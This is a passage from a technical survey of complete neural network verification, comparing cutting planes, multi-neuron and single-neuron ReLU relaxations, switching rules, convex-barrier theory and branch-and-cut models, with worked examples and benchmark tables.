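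A cut can also remain valid in later verification queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses when a later query concerns the same network and its input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier query. Each clause rules out a combination of splits that contains no counterexample, and shrinking the region or the forbidden set cannot create one. Someone looking for the largest radius at which an image is robust could therefore keep all the clauses learned at a larger radius when trying a smaller one.

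All these cuts tighten the final bound but leave one source of looseness, because the ranges l and u of the hidden neurons usually stay as the verifier computed them at the root. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clip-and-Verify* that cuts cannot improve these ranges directly and efficiently, and shrink the ranges with linear constraints instead. The constraints come from the splits, or from the output bound itself, since only inputs where that bound is negative can still be counterexamples.

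In the two-neuron example, the root bound is f ≥ 0.5 − x1, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On this smaller box, h1 and h2 range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the upper sides of the triangles become y ≤ 0.8h + 0.4. The new bound is f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1, so two bound computations prove the property without any splits.

Shrinking the box is the faster but less precise of two variants. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, updating all ranges took about 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to propagate them again. The other variant keeps the constraints themselves and optimises their multipliers one at a time for each neuron. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, at similar accuracy. *Clip-and-Verify* reports up to 96% fewer subproblems on the most favourable instances.

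## The case for tightening only where it is worth the cost

β-CROWN uses triangles in every subproblem, MN-BaB adds its joint constraints in every subproblem, and GCP-CROWN applies each new cut to all later bounds. But a subproblem that is one split away from a proof gains little from a tighter bound, while one that would otherwise grow into thousands of subproblems may gain a lot. Neurons differ too, since a few loose triangles can cause most of the error. MN-BaB's Cost Adjusted Branching already weighs benefit against computation when it picks a split, and a verifier can choose its relaxations in the same way.

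### One ReLU and all its inputs

Selective tightening needs a relaxation that the verifier can tighten in small steps. One candidate constrains a single ReLU at a time but is tighter than the triangle relaxation.

The triangle relates a ReLU's output y only to its input h, which is a weighted sum, h = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b, of values from the previous layer, each with its own range. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the sum and the ReLU together, using a formulation that keeps the ReLU indicator z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives an equivalent formulation without z and proves that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter, given only the ranges of x1, …, xd. The convex relaxation barrier of Salman and colleagues doesn't apply to these formulations, because it concerns relaxations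 that relate y to h alone.

The triangle relaxation can be much looser than the relaxation over all inputs. Suppose h is the sum of n inputs, each between −1 and 1, with half of them at 1 and half at −1. Then h = 0 and the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to n/2. The relaxation over all inputs allows only 0, because this point is a corner of the input box, where the convex hull contains only the neuron's true output.

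To write the relaxation down, let hi_i be the end of x_i's range that makes w_i·x_i largest, and lo_i the end that makes it smallest. Every subset I of the inputs gives one inequality:

y ≤ (sum over I of w_i·(x_i − lo_i·(1 − z))) + (b + sum over the other inputs of w_i·hi_i)·z.

If the neuron is active, z = 1 and the right-hand side is h with some inputs replaced by their most favourable values, so it is at least h. If the neuron is inactive, z = 0 and every remaining term is zero or positive. The inequality therefore holds in both cases. The empty subset gives y ≤ u·z and the full subset gives y ≤ h − l(1 − z), with l and u from interval arithmetic. These two bounds produce the triangle, and the other subsets tighten it.

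A neuron with d inputs has one inequality for each of the 2^d subsets of those inputs. A neuron in the second layer of Base, one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the oval benchmarks, has up to 128 inputs, so it alone can have about 3·10^38 inequalities. A verifier cannot list them all, but it can quickly find the one that a given relaxed point violates most. To do so, it makes one pass over the inputs and, for each input i, adds the smaller of w_i·(x_i − lo_i·(1 − z)) and w_i·hi_i·z to the right-hand side.

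In the two-neuron example, the triangle relaxation is loosest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y1 = 1.5 and z1 = 0.75. For the first neuron, x1 contributes 1.25 if it is in the subset and 0.75 if it is not, so the verifier leaves it out. For x2, the values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the verifier includes it. This gives y1 ≤ x2 + (1 − z1) + z1 = 1 + x2. The same calculation for the second neuron gives y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Together, the two inequalities prove the property, as the previous section showed.

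Joint constraints can still give tighter bounds than these inequalities. Suppose the network also passes x1 straight to the output, so that f = t + x1 − y1 − y2. The triangles give a lower bound of t − 2, and so do the inequalities over all inputs, since they still allow y1 = y2 = 1 at x1 = x2 = 0. The joint constraint y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1 gives the exact bound, t − 1.

### Adding only the violated inequalities

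The original way to use this relaxation is to solve a linear program with the two basic limits, add the most violated inequalities, and solve again. This works on small networks but relies on a general solver. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, replaced the solver with gradient ascent on dual variables, which runs on a GPU. An inequality whose multiplier is zero has no effect on the bound, so their method stores multipliers only for a small active set:

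1. Start with the two basic limits for every neuron and raise the bound by gradient ascent.
2. Take the point where the current relaxed problem reaches its minimum. For each neuron, find the inequality that this point violates most and add it to the set.
3. Continue the ascent with the larger set, and return to step 2 after a fixed number of steps.

Leaving out inequalities can only loosen the bound, so the result is still sound. The point in step 2 is generally not the optimum of the linear program, even after the ascent has converged, so the method may pick different inequalities than a solver would. De Palma and colleagues accept this because computing the optimum each time would eliminate the speed advantage.

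One experiment began with 500 steps using the basic limits, then added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the bounds after 600 steps were already tighter on average than those from Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, and took about a twentieth of the time. Part of this speed-up comes from using a GPU, but a version on four CPU threads also produced better bounds than Gurobi in less time.

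Each added inequality still takes memory and slows every later step. Each one also needs a pass through the layer with some of the weights set to zero, which requires special low-level code for convolutions. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) addresses the memory problem. Its second method, Saddle Point, stores a few running sums over all the multipliers instead of each multiplier, so its memory use doesn't grow as it adds inequalities. In exchange, it caps the total multiplier for each neuron, which can keep it from reaching the best bound.

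De Palma and colleagues also warn that a verifier should keep the limits based on the computed l and u alongside the new inequalities. The range from l to u can be narrower than the input ranges imply, so without those limits the new relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation.

### When to switch to the tighter bound

An active set limits the number of inequalities but not the number of subproblems that use them. De Palma and colleagues therefore use two bounding methods, a fast one with only the basic constraints and a tighter one with active sets, and choose between them during the search.

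At the root, the verifier computes both bounds and records the difference Δ. As the search goes on, it keeps a moving average i of how much the bound rises from a subproblem to its children. Suppose the fast bound of a subproblem's parent is −g. If every split raises the bound by i, the search needs g/i more levels, and a complete tree of that depth has

2^(g/i + 1) − 1

subproblems. The tighter method starts Δ higher, so its estimated tree has

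2^((g − Δ)/i + 1) − 1.

The verifier uses the tighter method for this subproblem and its children if the first number divided by the second is greater than c, where c is a rough estimate of how many times longer the tighter bound takes. This is the break-even condition from the first section applied to one subtree, except that it omits the set-up work S and replaces N_loose and N_tight with estimates from earlier splits.

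For example, let g = 1 and Δ = 0.3. If each split raises the bound by 0.1, the tighter bound shrinks the estimated tree from 2,047 subproblems to 255, so it saves time if it takes less than 8 times as long per subproblem. If each split raises the bound by 0.3, the tree shrinks from about 19 subproblems to 9, and the tighter bound saves time only if it takes less than about twice as long.

For large trees the ratio is close to 2^(Δ/i), which does not depend on g, so the verifier switches when the extra tightness improves the bound by more than log2(c) levels of splits would. How far the bound lies below zero matters only near the end of a branch. If Δ alone would bring the bound above zero, the second formula gives less than one subproblem, which is impossible. An implementation that counts this as one subproblem would keep the fast bound wherever the fast tree has fewer than c subproblems.

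The estimates are crude because they assume that every subtree is complete and that the tighter method gains as much deep in the tree as at the root.

### What switching gained

De Palma and colleagues tested the rule on 100 true properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. They set a one-hour limit, used BaBSR for branching and ran 100 ascent steps for the tighter method. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of time-outs.

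| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast everywhere | 826.6 s; 68,582; 19% | 533.8 s; 35,877; 12% | 253.4 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Tighter everywhere | 422.3 s; 9,472; 7% | 169.7 s; 1,873; 3% | 227.3 s; 2,302; 2% |
| Switching | 415.2 s; 10,449; 7% | 163.0 s; 2,402; 3% | 199.7 s; 2,710; 2% |

Most of the gain comes from the tighter relaxation, which a verifier can use without any switching. The time per subproblem suggests that each tighter bound took 3.6 to 6.1 times as long as a fast one, while the trees shrank by a factor of 7 on Base, 19 on Wide and 4 on Deep. On Deep, the smaller tree barely makes up for the extra computation.

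Switching reduced the average time by a further 2% on Base, 4% on Wide and 12% on Deep, but settled no additional properties. These averages include time-outs, which make the savings look smaller. If each time-out took the full hour, switching saved about 4%, 11% and 18% of the time on the properties that the verifier settled. These savings are useful but small next to the effect of the relaxation, perhaps because De Palma and colleagues chose a benchmark of difficult properties. A rule that avoids unnecessary tightening should save more on a collection with many easy properties.

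Earlier switching heuristics in the active-set paper cut the average time from 422 to 403 seconds on Base and from 227 to 198 on Deep, but increased it from 170 to 180 on Wide. The later rule avoids the slowdown on Wide, but is slightly slower than the earlier heuristics on the other two networks.

Letting the tighter method run longer shows where extra tightness stops paying. All the versions below use switching.

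| Ascent steps for the tighter method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415.2 s; 10,449; 7% | 163.0 s; 2,402; 3% | 199.7 s; 2,710; 2% |
| 600 | 360.2 s; 4,806; 6% | 181.3 s; 1,404; 3% | 148.1 s; 1,062; 1% |
| 1,650 | 463.0 s; 7,485; 6% | 286.0 s; 1,635; 3% | 250.5 s; 1,119; 1% |

Running 600 steps settled one more property on each of Base and Deep and lowered the average time on both. Harder properties took less time and easier ones took more. With 1,650 steps, the average time rose on all three networks. The number of subproblems also rose, which is odd because a tighter bound would normally reduce it. This is probably because a slower method has a larger c, so the rule selects it less often and the fast method is used on more of the tree.

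The same inequalities did much worse inside general solvers. When Gurobi solved the whole mixed-integer problem with them as cuts, it timed out on 82% of the properties for Base, 64% for Wide and 91% for Deep. Branch-and-bound with Gurobi computing the bounds timed out on 15%, 6% and 2%. It was slower on average than the fast GPU method but timed out less often. De Palma and colleagues call this performance poor and conclude that tighter bounds help only if a verifier can compute them efficiently. But the lower time-out rates suggest that on hard properties, tight bounds can beat fast, loose ones even when they are slow to compute.

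Semidefinite relaxations can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer. In their basic form, they use a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons, which comes to about 39 million entries for the 6,244 ReLUs of the Wide network. A switching rule would therefore select such a bound only when the predicted reduction in the tree was very large.

### Joint bounds for two or three neurons

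The switching rule selects subproblems, but a verifier can also select neurons and build joint constraints for only a few of them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, by Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz, does this once, before the search begins. They argue that a branching heuristic already looks for neurons whose single-neuron relaxation is too loose, so the verifier can include such a neuron in a joint constraint instead of splitting it.

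Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, the CPU-based verifier. It works in rounds:

1. Propagate single-neuron bounds to get a range for every neuron. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Score each unstable neuron. The score, adapted from the branching heuristic of Shi and colleagues, comes from bounding the network's output separately for each case of the neuron, such as active and inactive. Combining the cases gives a range for the output, and the average width of this range is the score.
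3. Choose the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
4. Build joint constraints for these neurons.
5. Use a linear-programming solver to tighten the ranges of all neurons under these constraints, first forwards through the layers and then backwards.

The verifier stops tightening after ten rounds, or earlier if a round changes nothing. Marabou then runs its usual search from the tighter ranges, with single-neuron bounds in every subproblem. The joint constraints are used only before the search, so they add to the set-up work S but leave the work per subproblem almost unchanged.

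Step 4 fixes the coefficients of each constraint in advance and computes only the constant. For every neuron in the group, it takes the difference between the output y and a sloped line in h, then adds these differences together with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Two neurons give 4 combinations, three give 20 and four would give 72, so Shmuel and Katz limit groups to three neurons.

In the two-neuron example the upper sides of the triangles have slope 1/2, and one of the combinations is

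(y1 − h1/2) + (y2 − h2/2) ≤ D.

The triangles alone bound each difference by 1, so D = 2. The method then goes through the four combinations of active and inactive neurons, uses the exact line for each neuron, and keeps the largest constant. If both neurons are active, the left-hand side is (h1 + h2)/2 = x1, which is at most 1. If only the first is active, it is (h1 − h2)/2 = x2, also at most 1. The other two cases give −x2 and −x1. So D = 1, which gives the joint constraint from the first section and proves the property. This takes four extra bound computations, but the verifier doesn't have to compute a convex hull or carry four subproblems through the search.

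### How many queries partial relaxation solved

Shmuel and Katz compared three versions of Marabou on small MNIST classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. The first used the partial method before the search, the second used only single-neuron bounds, and the third built joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, in groups of neighbours. Each query ran on a dual-core machine with a time limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours).

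Four of the networks are piecewise linear. Three use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, and the fourth, ReluSignMax, mixes ReLU, sign and maximum functions. The table gives the number of queries solved and the average time per solved query.

| Network | Queries | Partial | Single-neuron | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5 × 100 | 100 | 100; 67 s | 97; 129 s | 40; 5,003 s |
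| LeakyReLU 8 × 100 | 100 | 98; 294 s | 33; 501 s | 0 |
| LeakyReLU 14 × 28 | 36 | 29; 1,321 s | 26; 16 s | 0 |
| ReluSignMax | 36 | 18; 6,138 s | 18; 6,742 s | 0 |
| Total | 272 | 245; 752 s | 174; 866 s | 40; 5,003 s |

(The paper's text gives 156 as the single-neuron total, but the rows of its table add up to 174. The 40% improvement that it reports also fits 174, while 156 is the sum without ReluSignMax.)

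Partial relaxation solved 71 more queries in total than single-neuron bounds did, but 65 of them were on one network, LeakyReLU 8 × 100. On each of the other networks, it solved at most three more.

Full joint bounds can require so much computation that the third version solved nothing within the time limit on three of the four networks. However, this version is a stand-in that uses the same code as the partial method, not an established multi-neuron verifier. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with k-ReLU, PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work, so the 40 solved queries are weak evidence of how a GPU verifier such as MN-BaB would have done.

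The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons did best on one network, ReluBilinearSoftmax, which is not piecewise linear because it includes multiplications and a softmax. This version solved all 36 queries, while partial relaxation solved 29 and single-neuron bounds solved 10. It took 6,485 seconds on average and partial relaxation took 54, so the ranking depends on the generous time limit. With a one-hour limit, partial relaxation would probably have solved the most queries. On the sixth network, LeakyReluSigmoid, partial relaxation solved 27 of 36 queries and each of the other versions solved 18.

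Over all six networks and 344 queries, Marabou solved 301 with partial relaxation and 202 with single-neuron bounds. When Shmuel and Katz kept linear-programming passes through the layers but left out the joint constraints, it solved only 194, so the extra linear programming doesn't account for the gain. In a separate experiment, they picked a layer and its neurons at random, and Marabou still solved 273, so 71 of the 99 additional queries did not depend on the score.

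The score helped on only two networks, raising the number of solved queries from 10 to 29 on ReluBilinearSoftmax and from 9 to 18 on ReluSignMax. On the other four, including the one that produced most of the gain, choosing neurons at random worked equally well. This weakens the case for careful selection, at least on networks this small, where two or three neurons make up a noticeable share of a layer. The number of rounds mattered little. A single round solved 298 queries, three fewer than ten rounds, and reduced the average time from 619 to 451 seconds.

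Shmuel and Katz also found several dozen easy queries, spread across every network except LeakyReluSigmoid, that Marabou solved faster without the joint constraints. The partial method limits how many neurons it constrains, but it does the same preparation for every query that the first round of single-neuron bounds leaves unsolved. A verifier could avoid much of this overhead by starting the search with single-neuron bounds and building joint constraints only for queries still unsolved after a short time.

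## What theory says about replacing splits with tighter relaxations

In the two-neuron example, one joint constraint made every split unnecessary. Theoretical results can settle whether a tight enough relaxation would do the same for every network. When splits are still needed, there are only partial results on how much a tighter relaxation shrinks the tree, and most of them come from integer programming.

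### Constraints within one layer

Mao and colleagues study idealised relaxations tighter than any verifier could compute in practice. They count each affine map and each row of ReLUs as a separate layer. Their relaxation P_1 goes through the layers in order, starting at each one from the convex region already computed for the layer's inputs and adding every linear inequality that holds between its inputs and outputs over that region. This amounts to taking the convex hull of the whole layer, however many neurons it has. k-ReLU and PRIMA are looser versions of P_1 because they use only small groups of neurons.

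Multi-neuron relaxations with enough neurons per group are exact on networks with a single hidden layer, a result that Mao and colleagues credit to Baader and colleagues. The output of such a network is a linear function of the hidden values, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. This argument fails with a second hidden layer because the function that follows the first layer is no longer linear, so its minimum over the hull can be lower than its minimum over the values the first layer can produce.

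A small change to the two-neuron example shows the failure. Subtract 1 from both sums, so that h1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 = x1 − x2 − 1. Now h1 + h2 = 2·x1 − 2 is never positive, so the two neurons are never active together and at least one of y1 and y2 is always 0. Let the rest of the network compute

f = 0.25 − min(y1, y2), where min(y1, y2) = y1 − ReLU(y1 − y2).

The true value of f is 0.25 on the whole box. But the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) give y = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), so the hull of the first layer must contain the midpoint of these two values of y, (0.5, 0.5), where f = −0.25. Constraints on the later layers can't remove this point, because each must hold for every value that the earlier constraints allow.

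Mao and colleagues prove that for every convex polytope of inputs and every number T, there is a ReLU network for which the lower bound from P_1 is at least T below the true minimum. They build a network whose first part has actual outputs that leave a hole in their convex hull, and whose second part has its minimum in that hole. Larger output weights then make the error as large as desired. They also prove that the computed output range can be any number of times wider than the true one.

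### Constraints across several layers

The relaxation P_r takes the hull of r consecutive layers. If r equals the number of layers L, this is the hull of the whole network, which is exact but impractical to compute. Mao and colleagues show that no fixed share of the layers below 100% is enough to guarantee a bounded error. For every α < 1 and every T, there is a network on which windows of αL layers (rounded down, but at least one) leave an error of at least T.

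The proof starts with a network on which P_1 fails and adds layers between its two parts. These layers copy their inputs unchanged, so the network computes the same function as before. Once there are more copying layers than a window can span, no constraint involves both parts. The modified example has five layers by this count before the copying layers are added. Adding 55 is enough to defeat windows that cover 90% of the layers, since the network then has 60 layers and each window spans 54. The result extends to sigmoid, tanh and every other activation that is not a polynomial.

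Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier and conclude that no complete verifier can rely on convex relaxation alone. That conclusion is too strong if read literally, because their own P_L is exact. The theorem rules out relaxations with a limited window. The barrier applies to PRIMA's constraints, which MN-BaB uses, because they stay within one layer. GCP-CROWN's cuts can link any layers, and Mao and colleagues class the method as a looser version of P_L. No theorem here prevents such cuts from being exact, but the difficulty is finding good ones.

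The result also implies little about trained networks. For each relaxation, it provides a network designed to make that relaxation fail, but it doesn't estimate the error on networks people use. The padded networks are especially artificial because a verifier could delete the copying layers before it starts. A proof also doesn't need an exact bound. If the constant in the modified example were 0.75 instead of 0.25, the bound from P_1 would be 0.25, which is loose by 0.5 but high enough to prove the property.

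### Splitting the region or rewriting the network

Splitting on h1 restores exactness in the modified example. One half has y2 = 0 and the other has y1 = 0, so the possible values of (y1, y2) in each half form a line segment, which has no hole, and P_1 gives the true minimum of 0.25. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that P_1 is exact on every piece if the verifier divides the inputs into convex polytopes and each piece is still a convex polytope after every layer.

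Fixing the state of every ReLU always produces such pieces, but fewer pieces can be enough. An activation pattern records which neurons are active for a given input. The modified example has three patterns but needs only two pieces. To compute the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, Mao and colleagues use a network with 2^(d−1) activation patterns. They show that branch-and-bound with single-neuron bounds has to go through all of them to get the exact upper bound, while P_1 needs no splits.

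For two inputs, the network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 lowers this bound to the true maximum of 1.

They also state that, to compute exact bounds, branch-and-bound needs at most as many subproblems as there are activation patterns with multi-neuron relaxations, and at least as many with single-neuron relaxations. The single-neuron claim holds only as a worst-case guarantee. For example, a single ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1 has two activation patterns, but its triangle relaxation gives the exact output range, 0 to 1, without splitting. The comparison also allows the two counts to be equal, and it applies only to exact bounds, which are not necessary for a proof.

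The other proposed remedy is to rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues state that, on a given input region, every ReLU network is equivalent to one for which P_1 is exact. Their construction adds neurons that copy the inputs through every hidden layer. This does not seem to work on the modified example. With the copies included, the midpoint of the two real behaviours is x = (1, 0), y = (0.5, 0.5). This point still lies in the hull, and f is still −0.25 there because the rest of the network doesn't use the copies.

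The statement itself is true for a simpler reason. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f on the region, two extra ReLUs can clip the output to the range from m to M. This leaves f unchanged on the region and makes even interval arithmetic exact. But whoever adds the ReLUs must already know m and M, the values the verifier is meant to compute. Rewriting the network therefore does not make the proof easier, and on a single fixed region it gives multi-neuron relaxations no advantage. The earlier result of Baader and colleagues, that triangles cannot be exact for any network computing a maximum, can therefore hold only when the same network must be analyzed exactly on many boxes.

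### A model of the smaller tree

The estimate behind De Palma and colleagues' switching rule, applied to the whole tree instead of one subtree, roughly indicates how many splits a tighter relaxation saves when some are still necessary. If the gap at the root is G and every split improves the bound by g in both halves, the tree has depth ⌈G/g⌉ and 2^⌈G/g⌉ leaves.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The last column shows how many times as long each bound can take before the cuts stop saving time, ignoring the set-up work S.

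| Relaxation | Gap at the root | Gain per split | Depth | Leaves | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10 | 1,024 | – |
| Cuts, same gain per split | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 128 | 8 |
| Cuts, slightly lower gain | 0.7 | 0.08 | 9 | 512 | 2 |
| Cuts, lower gain still | 0.7 | 0.07 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

If the cuts close 30% of the gap and splits remain as effective as before, the tree shrinks to an eighth of its size. If the cuts also reduce the gain per split by 20%, the tree only halves, and if they reduce it by 30%, the tree doesn't shrink. In this model, cuts stop helping when they reduce the gain per split by the same proportion as the gap.

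Some reduction is likely, because cuts and splits often remove the same error. The network with m separate copies of the original two-neuron example shows how much this can matter. Take 10 copies, for which the root bound is −9.5. Suppose a verifier has only a weakened joint constraint for each copy,

y1 + y2 ≤ 1.6 + (h1 + h2)/2.

The weakened constraints reduce the error from 1 to 0.6 per copy and raise the root bound to −5.5. But a single unsettled copy still keeps the bound below zero, so the search has to split every copy. The tree has at least 3^10 = 59,049 leaves with or without the weakened constraints. If the verifier instead has the full-strength constraint for 4 of the 10 copies, the root bound is again −5.5, but the tree needs only 3^6 = 729 leaves.

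Two relaxations can therefore give the same root bound but very different search trees. A relaxation saves splits if it removes all the error from a few neurons, but it may save none if it removes only part of the error from many. A tighter root bound is weak evidence of a faster search unless the experiment also counts subproblems.

In this model, cuts are more promising for hard problems because closing the same fraction of the gap removes more levels from a deeper tree. Cuts that close a fifth of the gap remove two levels from a tree of depth 10, making it 4 times smaller, and four levels from a tree of depth 20, making it 16 times smaller. This again assumes that the gain per split stays the same.

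### How many cuts, and where

Integer programming has a more detailed version of this model, in which a solver alternates between splitting a problem and adding rounds of cuts. Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut*, assume that each round of cuts closes c of a gap Z and adds one node to the tree. If every split gains r in both halves, then k rounds of cuts at the root leave a tree of depth (Z − ck)/r, rounded up, and the total number of nodes is

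k + 2^(depth + 1) − 1.

Because the tree's depth is rounded up to a whole number of levels, a round of cuts may not make the tree shallower. With Z = 1, r = 0.1 and c = 0.03, the tree without cuts has 2,047 nodes. Three rounds of cuts add one node each without removing a level, so the total rises to 2,050. The fourth round removes a level, and the total falls to 1,027. Someone who tested the cuts one round at a time might therefore give up too early.

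If every round is equally strong and every node takes the same time, cuts replace almost all the splits. Kazachkov and colleagues prove that the smallest tree then has at most ⌊log₂⌈r/c⌉⌋ levels of splits, no matter how large the gap is. In this example, the smallest tree has 30 rounds of cuts and one split, for a total of 33 nodes.

The result depends on the thirtieth round being as strong as the first, which is unrealistic. On 12 integer programs that Kazachkov and colleagues tested, later rounds tended to improve the bound less and less. They therefore also analyse a model in which round k gains only c/k. As the gap grows, the share of it that cuts prove, under a near-optimal number of rounds, approaches

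c·ln 2 / (r + c·ln 2).

With the same c and r this is about 17%, so splits do most of the work.

Cuts also slow down each node. For cuts of constant strength, Kazachkov and colleagues prove that if the time per node grows at most polynomially with the number of cuts, the fastest tree contains at least one cut whenever the gap is large enough. This is because a tree of splits grows exponentially with the gap, while closing the whole gap with cuts takes only polynomial time. Conversely, for any fixed problem, pure splitting is fastest if cuts slow the nodes enough. These theorems are consistent with the finding that tighter bounds help mainly on harder properties, but they don't show how large the gap must be before cuts help for any particular neural network.

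The same theory helps address whether to tighten the relaxation at the root, as GCP-CROWN does with its solver cuts, or only in selected subproblems. If every split improves the bound equally in both halves, at least one of the fastest trees has all its cuts at the root. Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, extend this result to several kinds of cuts, to cuts that weaken from round to round, and to cuts that take time to generate.

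But ReLU splits often raise the bound more in one half than in the other. In the original two-neuron example, the first split raised it by 1 in one half and not at all in the other. When splits are this uneven, a cut deep in the tree can be better than one at the root. In an example from Kazachkov and colleagues, the bound must rise by 7. Each split raises it by 3 in one half and 7 in the other, while a cut raises it by 2 but makes later nodes take 1.5 times as long. Splitting alone takes 7 units of time. Adding a cut at the root increases this to 8.5, while cutting at the last open leaf instead of splitting it reduces the time to 6.5.

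Han and Kazachkov prove that even when the two halves of a split gain different amounts, the best tree with cuts only at the root takes longer than the fastest tree by at most a bounded factor. In their simulations, the difference was much smaller than the proof allows. This gives some support to tightening once at the root, but their model assumes that a round of cuts never gains more than the weaker half of a split. The joint constraint in the two-neuron example breaks that assumption, since it gains 1 and the weaker half gains 0.

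In both models, cuts also don't change the gain per split, so the models leave out the effect that made the cuts useless in the last row of the table. That effect can even make cuts harmful. Han and Kazachkov cite a theorem by Shah, Dey and Molinaro that adding a single cut can make a branch-and-bound tree exponentially larger. The theorem is about integer programs in general. In the GCP-CROWN experiments, the Deep network also needed more branches with solver cuts than without, but the experiments did not establish why.

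### Counting the steps of a proof

Other theoretical work studies the shortest possible proof, without assuming fixed gains. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020) considers problems in which every variable must be 0 or 1, allowing splits on a single variable and cuts that follow from considering both values of a single variable. If the relaxation is a polytope, cuts never need more steps than splits.

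A proof that tightens the relaxation with cuts can need exponentially fewer steps than one that splits. One example is the problem of choosing as many vertices as possible, with no two joined by an edge, from a graph of m separate triangles. The answer is m, one vertex per triangle, but the relaxation sets every variable to 1/2 and gives a bound of 3m/2. Adding one cut per triangle, which limits the sum of its three variables to 1, closes the gap in m steps. Any proof by splitting takes at least 2^(m+1) − 2 steps.

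This exponential advantage carries over to ReLU networks, because the m copies of the two-neuron example have the same structure. The proof does not establish the more general theorem, that cuts never need more steps, for networks. It assumes that all variables are integers, whereas the exact encoding of a network combines the ReLU indicators z with continuous inputs and outputs. The theorem also compares only the number of steps, not how long each one takes or how hard it is to find the right cut.

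The theorem also allows cuts that involve every variable at once, whereas verifiers build their constraints from small groups of neurons. In a second paper with the same title, Basu, Conforti and colleagues (2020) show how much this can matter. If n is odd and at most half of n binary variables may be 1, a cut that involves fewer than half of the variables removes nothing, because every combination of zeros and ones on those variables is possible when the others are all 0. Multi-neuron constraints on three to five neurons might face a similar limit in wide layers, but the proof does not cover them.

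The comparison also depends on which splits the search may use. If all variables are integers and the search may split on sums, for example into z1 + z2 ≤ 0 and z1 + z2 ≥ 1, it can reproduce any proof that uses the corresponding cuts in at most three times as many steps. This guarantee does not apply to verifiers that split one neuron at a time.

Basu and colleagues also prove that combining cuts and splits can be exponentially better than using either alone. A similar result for ReLU networks follows from the two examples in this section. Take the m copies, add one separate pair of neurons from the modified example, and let

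f = 2m + 0.5 − (the sum of the copies' outputs) − 2·min(y1, y2),

where y1 and y2 belong to the added pair. The true minimum is 0.5. Triangles with neuron splits need at least 3^m leaves. Constraints within single layers, however tight, give −0.5 at the root and cannot prove the property without a split. With the joint constraints in place, one split on the added pair is enough, and the proof takes three bounds.

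## Does the answer change when inputs are split instead of neurons?

Most of the experiments so far verified image classifiers by splitting neurons. When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input box instead, which changes the tradeoff between tighter bounds and faster subproblems. Each input split tightens the triangle relaxations of many neurons at once, so the search itself provides part of the benefit of a tighter relaxation. The subproblems are also very quick to bound, so extra constraints must take little time to be worthwhile.

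### What a smaller box does to the triangles

A triangle is loosest at h = 0, where its upper side lies |l|·u/(u − l) above the true output. This gap is 1 for a neuron that ranges over [−2, 2] and 0.5 for one that ranges over [−1, 1], and it is at most a quarter of the width u − l. If the verifier halves the range of every input, the width of every first-layer neuron's range halves, and so does the largest possible gap. Ranges in later layers can shrink by more than half, because the triangles before them are tighter. Some neurons also become stable. In the two-neuron example, h1 = x1 + x2 can't be negative on the quarter of the box where x1 and x2 are both positive.

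Input splits are also simpler to enforce. Halving an input box gives two smaller boxes, so ordinary bound propagation can minimise over each one directly, without the multipliers that β-CROWN needs for neuron splits.

Splitting inputs is difficult when a network has many of them, because halving all d input ranges produces 2^d boxes. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have five inputs and so need 32 boxes, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels and needs about 10^236. A verifier can split one input at a time and stop early, but each split achieves little when there are many inputs. If a first-layer neuron weights all its inputs equally, halving one of five input ranges narrows the neuron's range by 10%, while halving one of 784 narrows it by 0.06%. Li and colleagues cite this curse of dimensionality as their reason for splitting neurons.

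In the two-neuron example, the property holds if y1 + y2 stays below 2.5. The table shows a search that splits only x1 and leaves x2 between −1 and 1.

| Range of x1 | Range of h1 and of h2 | Upper bound on y1 + y2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 3 | Split |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | 1.33 | Proved |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2.67 | Split |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.8 | Proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 2.4 | Proved |

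This takes five bound computations, the same as neuron splitting. Splitting only x2 would take seven.

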